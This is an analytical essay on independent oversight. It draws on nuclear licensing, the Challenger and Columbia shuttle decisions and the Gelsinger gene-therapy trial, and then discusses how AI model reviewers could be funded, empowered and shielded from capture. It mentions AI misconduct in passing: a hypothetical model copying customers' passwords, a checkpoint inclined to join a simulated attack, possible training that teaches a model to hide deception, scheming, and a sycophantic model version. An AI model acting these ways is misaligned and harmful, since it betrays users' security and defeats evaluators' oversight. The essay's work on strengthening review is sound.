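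The legally required hearings on construction permits may also take place earlier. Under the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the presiding officer no longer has to make specific environmental findings, and the agency expects that the hearing could be held early enough not to delay the licence. But if commissioners hold it before their staff finish the review, they cannot use it to check the completed work.

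The order cut the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum and told it to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025), a standard Fermi 1 would certainly have met. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new rule, which he called "reflective of our mission" in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a good case for sparing a committee of nine from routine work when companies are proposing several new kinds of reactor.

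Losing the research reviews matters more. In 1956 the committee's most useful observation was that the government was not doing the experiments it needed to judge the reactor. Under the new rule the committee also loses its power to recommend new regulations and get an answer within 90 days. It could still point out a gap in the research while reviewing a particular design, but by then the company would have an 18-month deadline and money at stake.

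The NRC is also losing senior staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Boards and advisers rely on the staff's technical work, so these losses would affect them too. The commissioners who hear appeals from the boards also now have less job security, because Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a public reason connected to his work.

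A later president could withdraw the order, and a later commission could restore the committee's duties. The House has passed a bill that would write the committee's smaller role into law, but the Senate has not yet voted on it.

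## What happened when reviewers objected in spaceflight and gene therapy?

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 against engineers' advice, and seven astronauts died. In 2006 it launched the shuttle Discovery although its chief engineer and safety chief had voted no, and the crew came home safely. In 1997, a federal committee lost its power to approve gene therapy experiments on patients. By then, researchers had changed one of its approved trials without telling it, and a volunteer in that trial, Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999.

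### Challenger: a warning that stopped halfway up

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the seals, and forecasters expected the next morning to be much colder than 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest flight so far. They advised against launching below that temperature.

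Marshall's managers attacked the engineers' data, which NASA officials later said "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Their criticism had some basis, because the engineers' charts showed hot gas getting past the seals on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. But the charts left out the flights without damage. Investigators later counted every flight and found damaged seals on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four colder ones. This evidence for a stronger warning was available before the call, but nobody had compiled it.

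George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not recommend going against it. This gave Thiokol something close to a veto, but its managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their own engineers and sent NASA a written recommendation to launch. NASA was a major customer, and Thiokol's staff felt they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it safe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

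The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that the people who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still opposed it. They also did not clearly understand a warning from Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought they would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that the "reporting chain" had not required him to tell them about Thiokol's concerns.

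*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, questions the commission's emphasis on bad communication. NASA headquarters received a briefing on the damaged seals in August 1985 and flights continued, so better information might not have stopped this one. Still, no one could have learned from that briefing that the engineers who knew the seals best opposed this particular launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with surprise that nobody had invited a NASA safety representative to the teleconference, and that none belonged to the team that made the main decisions during the countdown. At Marshall, safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Marshall had formally restricted launches in 1985 because of the seals, but its booster manager waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

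Thiokol's engineers had no power to take their objection past their own managers, and no one independent of the shuttle programme could hold the launch until the people in charge had answered it.

### A technical authority after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

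The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes overconfident managers who relied on cumbersome regulations and neglected the fundamentals of safety. The investigators had expected to find a much stronger safety organisation than the one the Rogers Commission had criticised.

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly when a requirement is not met. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. It would also check independently whether a shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the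 shuttle flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards.

NASA put the authority in its chief engineer's office. It also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which ran independent tests and analyses for the whole agency, according to its implementation plan (NASA, 2004). The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel, judged that NASA had met the intent of the recommendation, in a 2005 report reproduced by SpaceRef. Shuttle managers no longer directly controlled the requirements their vehicle had to meet. Some panel members thought the shortcomings of NASA's leaders had made the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary.

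The chief engineer could now refuse a waiver that the shuttle's managers wanted. But he still worked for NASA's administrator, the head of the agency, and in 2006 the two disagreed.

### STS-121: two votes against a launch

On the first flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle. NASA removed the part of the insulation it had come from. Before the next flight, STS-121, engineers worried about the ice-frost ramps, wedges of foam that covered brackets on the tank. They believed no piece heavier than 0.2 pounds (about 90 grams) would come loose, but Spaceflight Now reported that they could not prove it.

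NASA designed a new ramp, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel. The old design lost only a little foam in the same conditions, so managers kept it for STS-121. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, objected at the time. In June 2006, at the formal review of Discovery's readiness to fly, both voted to delay the flight until NASA had redesigned the ramps. No shuttle had flown before with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

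Both men nevertheless wrote on the flight certificate that they did not oppose the decision to launch (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait in the International Space Station for rescue. Scolese called this undesirable but "viable" (*STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*). In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), the two officials repeated that they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight but believed the crew could return safely.

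Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, made the decision. He rejected the engineers' rating of the foam as a "probable/catastrophic" danger, as Harwood reports in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*. He also accepted the argument about the station, so in his view NASA was risking a vehicle and not a crew. The schedule mattered too, because NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and a long delay would have forced the remaining flights closer together and put pressure on the people preparing them.

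Griffin's argument about the crew relied on the station, which would help only if the foam did not destroy Discovery during the climb to orbit and the astronauts found any damage before they tried to come home. NASA had reduced the risk of missing damage by giving the crew a long boom with sensors for inspecting the shuttle's surface.

Griffin thought the danger was smaller than his reviewers did, so he partly discounted their warning, but he also knowingly accepted some risk because he was prepared to lose the shuttle.

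### Why the safe landing does not settle the argument

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. Harwood explains in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* that the engineers' "probable/catastrophic" rating meant foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttle's 17 remaining flights, not necessarily on this one. The safe landing therefore did not show that Griffin was right.

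If "probable" meant a 50% risk spread evenly over 17 flights, the risk was about 4% per flight. An engineer who fully believed the rating would therefore have given Discovery a 96% chance of landing safely, while someone who put the risk at 0.5% would have given it 99.5%. A person who thought the two estimates equally likely before the launch should have lowered the probability that the engineers' estimate was right only from 50% to 49% after the safe landing.

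The foam lost from the tank was better evidence than the landing, because NASA could compare its size and source with what each side had predicted. Before Challenger, managers had been reassured when shuttles repeatedly returned safely with damaged seals. The later flights cannot settle the dispute over the ramps either, because NASA eventually changed the design.

Griffin overrode his reviewers openly. The flight certificate showed their votes, and he explained his decision in public. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew who disagreed and why. O'Connor and Scolese could record a refusal, but they could not hold the launch until the new ramps were ready.

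### A committee that approved gene therapy trials

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells. In the 1970s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Its members, who included scientists and ethicists, wrote the first safety guidelines for genetically engineered microbes. In 1990, the committee approved a human gene therapy experiment for the first time. According to CancerNetwork, the FDA would not consider a proposal without the committee's approval.

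The committee's power came from NIH's rules for institutions that received NIH funding. Formally, the committee made recommendations to the NIH director. The FDA's power over trials came from Congress and did not depend on who paid for them.

The committee met in public, unlike the FDA's reviewers. At a meeting in December 1995, Philip Noguchi of the FDA said that public discussion of bad reactions in cystic fibrosis trials had helped his agency persuade other researchers to adjust their doses.

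In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA (NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After members of Congress and bioethicists objected, he offered to keep it with 15 members instead of 25 (BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise*). The committee endorsed the plan 12 to 0, with two abstentions, despite concerns that it would be useless without its approval power (BioWorld).

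The change became final in October 1997. Researchers no longer needed the committee's consent, but it could still discuss unusual trials in public. NIH argued that two agencies were doing the same work and that only the FDA had legal power to approve trials (NIH, 1997), which was a reasonable argument against requiring two approvals.

### What the committee advised on the Pennsylvania trial

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency is an inherited disease in which the liver cannot properly dispose of ammonia. Babies with the severe form often die within weeks, while people with the partial form may live fairly normally on medicines and a special diet. Mark Batshaw and James Wilson of the University of Pennsylvania wanted to use an altered adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, to carry a working gene into the liver. Their first trial would test safety in adults with the partial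 form, giving each successive group of three a higher dose.

The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (1995) record reviewers' concerns about the plan. Robert Erickson objected to giving a potentially toxic treatment to people with almost no symptoms, and would have found it more acceptable in children whose lives were in danger. Rochelle Hirschhorn suggested doing more animal studies with better viruses first. Stephen Straus found it hard to justify a trial in relatively healthy people. Batshaw answered that adults could give informed consent, and that some people without symptoms later die in their first crisis.

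The researchers planned to deliver the virus through a catheter in the hepatic artery so that it would reach only part of the liver. Erickson thought the procedure was too invasive and suggested an ordinary injection into a vein. Wilson said that studies in primates had found no difference in toxicity between the two routes, and he agreed to the change. Erickson then proposed approving the trial on that condition, and the committee approved it.

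### How the route changed back

The FDA then asked for studies of where an intravenous dose went in the body. In mice the virus reached many organs, including the ovaries, where traces lasted for 90 days. That raised the possibility that patients would pass the added gene to their children. The committee's policy treated such a finding as an "absolute stop", so the FDA put the application on hold. In baboons that received the virus through the hepatic artery, there was no sign of it in the ovaries or testes. The FDA and the researchers therefore went back to injecting the artery.

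Nobody told the committee. At a public meeting after Gelsinger's death, Batshaw apologised for this and Wilson called it an oversight, according to the NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999). The virus had also changed, and most of the animal studies in the original application concerned an earlier version.

The committee's loss of power in 1997 does not explain this. Gelsinger received his dose almost two and a half years after the first patient, so the trial must have started in the spring of 1997, several months before the new rules. The committee therefore still had its approval power when the researchers changed the route. But NIH's guidelines exempted modifications of gene transfer experiments from full review, and the committee had no routine way of learning that researchers had substantially changed a trial it had approved.

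### Would the original advice have saved Gelsinger?

Gelsinger was 18 and had the partial form of the disease. In September 1999 he received the highest dose in the trial. His immune system reacted violently, several organs failed, and he died four days later. The experts who met that December could not identify the exact cause, according to BioCentury's *Clues, hints, implications* (1999).

An injection into a vein might not have helped Gelsinger. Anne Pilaro of the FDA told the meeting that animals had suffered similar toxic effects whichever way they received the virus, and in 1995 Erickson had expected the same for the liver. Wilson was surprised by how far the virus had spread beyond Gelsinger's liver, but an intravenous dose would have spread too.

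The reviewers' doubts about using relatively healthy volunteers were more relevant, because Gelsinger could not have joined a trial limited to critically ill infants. But the committee approved the trial despite hearing those doubts, so it shares responsibility for the choice of volunteers with the researchers and the FDA, which had raised the same question.

The committee never saw some later warnings. In the fourth dose group, one patient's liver tests were abnormal enough to trigger the trial's stopping rule. The FDA let the researchers treat another patient, who had the same reaction. The researchers then treated the next patient without contacting the agency, and that patient had the reaction too. The FDA received a summary about two months later, and the researchers moved to the next dose without the discussion they had promised.

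Gelsinger's treatment also departed from what the FDA had approved. The researchers had agreed not to treat a man as one of the first two patients in a group without permission. He was the second patient at the highest dose, and the FDA said nobody had asked for permission. His ammonia level was higher on the day of treatment than when he enrolled. In a later letter, the FDA criticised the trial's handling of its ammonia limits and noted that the sponsor had never submitted some versions of the protocol.

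The FDA had full power to stop the trial and did so once it learned how ill Gelsinger was. Before that, it had not received prompt reports of the abnormal liver tests.

### The committee afterwards

In December 1999, officials were considering whether to restore the committee's power to approve trials (BioCentury's *Dickering over gene therapy*, 1999). They did not restore it, but from 2000 NIH required researchers to complete the committee's review before enrolling patients. This guaranteed the committee a chance to comment, though researchers could still ignore its advice.

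In 2018 NIH and the FDA proposed ending the special reviews of gene therapy because scientists had learned much more about its risks. Stanford bioethicist Mildred Cho told Pharmaceutical Processing World that, with gene editing approaching, it was "not the right time" to assume this. NIH ended the reviews in 2019.

In 1995 the committee could refuse a trial or attach a condition to its approval. But it could not require researchers to come back if they wanted to drop that condition, or hold the trial until they did. Restoring the committee's old power would not have fixed this problem, which the Pennsylvania trial revealed.

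## What makes a reviewer able to say no and be obeyed?

A right to refuse a release does little if the developer can replace the reviewer, cut off its funding, withhold evidence or wait for a deadline to pass. Research on AI auditing covers independence, payment and access well. It covers disagreements between reviewer and developer less, so the best evidence on those comes from the oversight of drugs, nuclear reactors and spaceflight.

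### Who appoints and removes the members

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks reviewers by who controls them. A team that reviews its own work ranks lowest. A second team under the same management ranks slightly higher, and a separate organisation paid by the company ranks higher again. Most outside audits of algorithms are of this last kind. The highest-ranked reviewer is appointed and paid by someone other than the company and has access rights that it can enforce.

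The reviewer could be a government body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices and company accounts. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms gather and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the firms.

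Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle much of the rest under public supervision. The researchers did not measure which regimes prevented more harm, so their study is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what works.

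How reviewers can be removed matters at least as much as how they are appointed, because a reviewer who can be fired after one refusal may never refuse. Rasser's plan protects reviewers with fixed terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes another protection at Meta's Oversight Board, where separate trustees must consent before anyone ends a member's contract.

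A company could also create an internal audit team of employees who report directly to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that such a team could check executives' claims and give employees a safe place to report misconduct. It would be quick to set up and would raise fewer concerns about confidentiality. But Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. The team would be more useful as a source of information for an outside reviewer than as a replacement for one.

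### Who pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. Kalkar and colleagues expect the same problem if AI developers keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a fee that doesn't depend on the result won't solve this, because the auditor may still want the next contract.

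Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which developers neither choose their reviewers nor pay them directly. One body would decide which organisations are qualified. A separately governed fund would collect fees from developers, assign a reviewer to each job and pay for the work, and neither developers nor reviewers would help run it. The fees would have to be compulsory, because voluntary funding can leave a reviewer dependent on the company it reviews. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, but the board still depends on Meta to add to the trust.

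An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013, cited by Stein and colleagues) had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid from a common pool and checked on a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

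Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a single system for paying reviewers because they consider the evidence too limited. They suggest research on industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk.

### Staff and raw evidence

Part-time directors, such as those on OpenAI's safety committee, rely on what executives tell them. Full-time staff could check that information, but Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety.

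The problems those employees can find depend on the evidence they are allowed to see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) distinguishes four kinds: high-level policies; logs and records of procedures; interviews and demonstrations; and the models themselves, with their test results. Policies can show that a rule exists but not whether anyone follows it. Halden, the hypothetical company whose model copied customers' passwords, might have an excellent written policy, but a reviewer would find the memo about the 3 bad runs only by reading internal records or talking to the tester.

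Employees may keep quiet even when a reviewer questions them. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, worries about confidentiality agreements and the money staff expect to make from a successful launch. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would help.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain each refusal. Without such rules, access can fall short even after a serious incident. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved.

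A company could also alter evidence before handing it over. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Reviewers therefore have to trust developers to some extent, which is a good reason to penalize developers heavily for providing false or incomplete records.

### Who must prove what

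A developer is better placed to prove that its model is safe than a reviewer is to prove it dangerous, because the developer has the model, the staff and the test results. Drug companies and reactor owners must show that their own products are safe. Rasser's plan puts the burden of proof on the government instead. This would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but a reviewer could not delay the release of Halden's model for long without establishing what the three bad runs meant.

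A developer can make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research that recommends safety cases as a key input to release decisions. Outside reviewers examined one from Google DeepMind, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the argument had important gaps given the rigour a release decision demands, and attributes them to the state of the field rather than to Google alone. Gaps like these hold up a release if the developer must prove safety, but the developer can acknowledge them and launch if the reviewer must prove danger.

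No developer can prove that a model is perfectly safe, so someone has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set these limits, with a margin of safety for unknowns.

The limits also have to be clear enough to apply. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning vague promises into yes-or-no checks, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case after release. A reviewer can easily enforce such checks. But a company could pass every check and still have a dangerous model, so the reviewer also needs a general power to refuse.

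### One incomplete file under two default rules

Suppose the law gives a reviewer 30 days to examine Halden's model, starting when the company announces the launch. Halden owes the reviewer 40 test results on day 1 but sends only 30, on day 12. The missing ten cover long jobs, the kind in which the model copies passwords. By day 30, the reviewer has found nothing wrong in the results it received.

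If the default is release, Halden launches on day 31. The reviewer could have refused on day 30, but not if it had to show evidence of danger, because it had none. Filing late did Halden no harm and shortened the review by 11 days.

If the default is refusal, Halden cannot launch on day 31. It spends ten days running the missing tests, and the reviewer spends five days reading the results. If the results are clean, Halden launches on day 46, 15 days late. If they show the copying, the reviewer can require a repair before launch.

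| | Release by default | Refusal by default |
|---|---|---|
| Day 31 | Halden launches without the ten results | Halden waits and runs the tests |
| Main pressure | On the reviewer, to find proof of danger by day 30 | On Halden, to complete its file |
| An understaffed reviewer | Lets dangerous models through | Holds up safe models |
| A hostile reviewer | Must refuse openly | Can block a model by doing nothing |

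Suppose each day of delay costs Halden and its customers $1 million, and a leak of passwords would do $1 billion in damage. The 15-day delay would cost $15 million, so it is worthwhile if the missing tests have more than a 1.5% chance of preventing the leak. That seems a reasonable price for a model that runs unattended with access to customers' passwords.

Refusal by default is therefore the better rule for an incomplete file, but the developer needs protection when the file is complete and the reviewer is slow. The law could start the 30 days only once the file is complete, and give the reviewer five days to list anything missing. A reviewer who then missed the deadline would have to explain why in public, and the developer could ask a court to order the reviewer to approve or refuse the release within a week.

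When the FDA reviewed thalidomide, a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time. Under the reactor review deadlines set in 2025, a reactor still needs approval even if the regulator is late. Under Rasser's plan, government orders lapse if the agency misses its deadlines. That makes sense for an emergency order against a model already on sale, because the government should not be able to keep it offline indefinitely without deciding. Before a launch, the same rule would reward a developer for withholding evidence, because the delay could allow the model to be released without approval.

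AI executives have previously supported rules that refuse a release by default. According to Salvador, Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment as part of "licensing requirements", a stronger rule than the one in OpenAI's June 2026 plan.

### Putting an override in writing

Reviewers make mistakes, so someone may need the power to overrule them. If that person has to publish signed reasons before the launch, outsiders can see who made the decision and whether the reasons address the objection. Publication also makes it much harder to claim later that the warning never arrived, but it does not guarantee that the reviewer will be obeyed. In 2006, NASA's administrator launched the shuttle over reviewers' objections and openly explained his decision.

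A written override can also increase a company's legal risk. Homewood and colleagues note that a review could help to establish negligence in court if it shows that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly. An executive who privately accepts a risk may therefore hesitate to sign a document admitting it. Companies may avoid voluntary reviews for the same reason, so requiring written overrides works best where the law requires the review.

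Companies can also override a reviewer without appearing to. Homewood and colleagues describe a policy in which a company delays training, internal use or release until it has fixed problems in certain key areas. A company that defined those areas itself could act only on the findings it agreed with and still seem to obey every finding that counted. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to publish which recommendations they intend to adopt and how they will do so. This would at least reveal the ones they left out.

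### Where an appeal goes

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that fails. The objector should not have to appeal to the manager who made the decision. Before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers could appeal only to the managers who made the decision. The FDA official who objected to eteplirsen was able to appeal to the commissioner, but even then the commissioner deferred to the person who had approved the drug.

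Developers need a fair hearing too. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report and add its reply to the record. Any remaining disputes could go to arbitration, as long as this did not significantly delay the audit.

The most important detail is whether a refusal stays in force during an appeal. If the appeal suspends it, the company can release the model, and losing the appeal later may change little, especially if the company has published the weights. If the refusal stays in force, the company loses money every day, even when the reviewer was wrong. It should stay in force, because a company can make up for lost sales more easily than the public can undo a release. But the appeal should then take days or weeks, since a wrongful refusal lasting a year could ruin a small developer.

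### Training, internal use and updates

A veto over public release doesn't stop a company from using a model internally, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including internal deployment, security and how managers make safety decisions.

Reviewing a model during training can reveal problems that may not show in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. An evaluator who saw a tendency to deceive rise and then suddenly fall could ask whether the developer had removed it or taught the model to hide it. Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in one checkpoint, from a model known as "Hacker-Opus", although it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

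These tests can run alongside training without delaying it. Stopping a training run is a much bigger step, which reviewers could reserve for serious findings. For internal use, they could start with milder orders, such as cutting a model's access to the internet or to the code of its successors.

Review bodies also need a rule for model updates, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a review should apply only to the version and uses that the reviewer examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that approval lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, but there is no agreed definition of a material change yet. If the definition is too broad, reviewers will have to examine many trivial updates. If it is too narrow, a developer could change a model gradually without needing a new review.

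### Capture by industry or by politicians

Critics of a powerful reviewer expect the industry to capture it, so that it serves the companies it is supposed to check. This can happen without bribery. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with AI company staff, so the evaluators may sincerely dismiss the same warnings that the staff do.

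Rasser replies that the present system is easier to capture, because companies can already determine what the government does by making claims that no one checks. This is a good argument for having a reviewer, but it does not prove that the reviewer would stay independent. Some practical safeguards would help. Brundage and colleagues want to bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and to impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. Kalkar and colleagues would stop reviewers from selling advice to the companies they evaluate and have an oversight body re-examine a random sample of reviews.

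Politicians could misuse a veto to punish a company they dislike or to favour a friendly one. Some safety researchers consider CAISI, the US government's testing institute, too political to be a regulator because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser agrees with this description and sees it as a reason to make the institute legally independent.

Fixed terms offer limited protection against a president who is willing to dismiss officials anyway, as happened to a nuclear commissioner in 2025. Written findings may protect companies better, since a court can use them to compare how the reviewer treated two similar models. It also helps to separate deciding which risks need regulating from reviewing the models. Kalkar and colleagues would give the first job to lawmakers, so that a reviewer could not invent a new danger to stop a particular company.

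### Too few independent experts

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. Many other experts work for the developers or own shares in them. If every developer asked for the most thorough audits at once, there would be too few auditors.

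Reviewers can work around part of the shortage. Homewood and colleagues propose pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to check compliance and protect secrets, with an evaluation firm that understands AI. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no stake in the result. Kalkar and colleagues suggest checking evaluators' competence by slipping test cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as forensic laboratories can do.

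The shortage of reviewers is a strong argument against reviewing every AI product, but a weaker one against reviewing only the few most capable models. It also makes refusal by default more disruptive, because models would have to wait for the same few reviewers. A government that adopts refusal by default should pay for enough reviewers before the rule takes effect.

### Blocking good models

The economist Sam Peltzman argued against strict approval rules in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He studied the 1962 law that required American drug companies to prove their products worked. The number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, and he concluded that patients had lost more from missing or late drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

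His critics answered that the decline had begun before the law and occurred in other countries too. They also disputed his use of sales to measure how much a drug helped, since doctors and patients often cannot tell whether a drug works. The law probably kept some good drugs from patients, but his figures are not a reliable estimate of how many.

The objection applies to AI too, because people harmed by a delay are hard to identify. A model that finds software flaws could help hospitals fix them before criminals attack, and nobody will know which attacks an earlier release would have prevented. But a 30-day review is far shorter than years of drug trials, and a reviewer can do more than approve or refuse a release. It could give hospitals and other trusted users access first, or require a repair.

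Rushing a release can also hurt the developer. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. He thinks internal auditors might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety work, and that the delay could have been in OpenAI's interest.

### Rivals who face no reviewer

Rasser warns that Chinese models are now nearly as capable as American ones and cheaper, so each unpredictable American shutdown gives customers a reason to switch. This objection is strongest against sudden orders with no end date, whereas a developer can plan for a 30-day review and prepare its launch during it. Rasser also wants allied countries to recognise each other's reviews, which could spare a developer from repeating the review in each country.

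A country can require foreign companies to pass the same review before they sell a model there, so that its own developers do not lose customers at home, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that anyone can download. If an open model can already do the same dangerous thing, refusing a new one protects few people. The reviewer should take that into account, but it should run its own tests of the open model, because every developer facing a refusal has a reason to claim that an existing model is just as dangerous.
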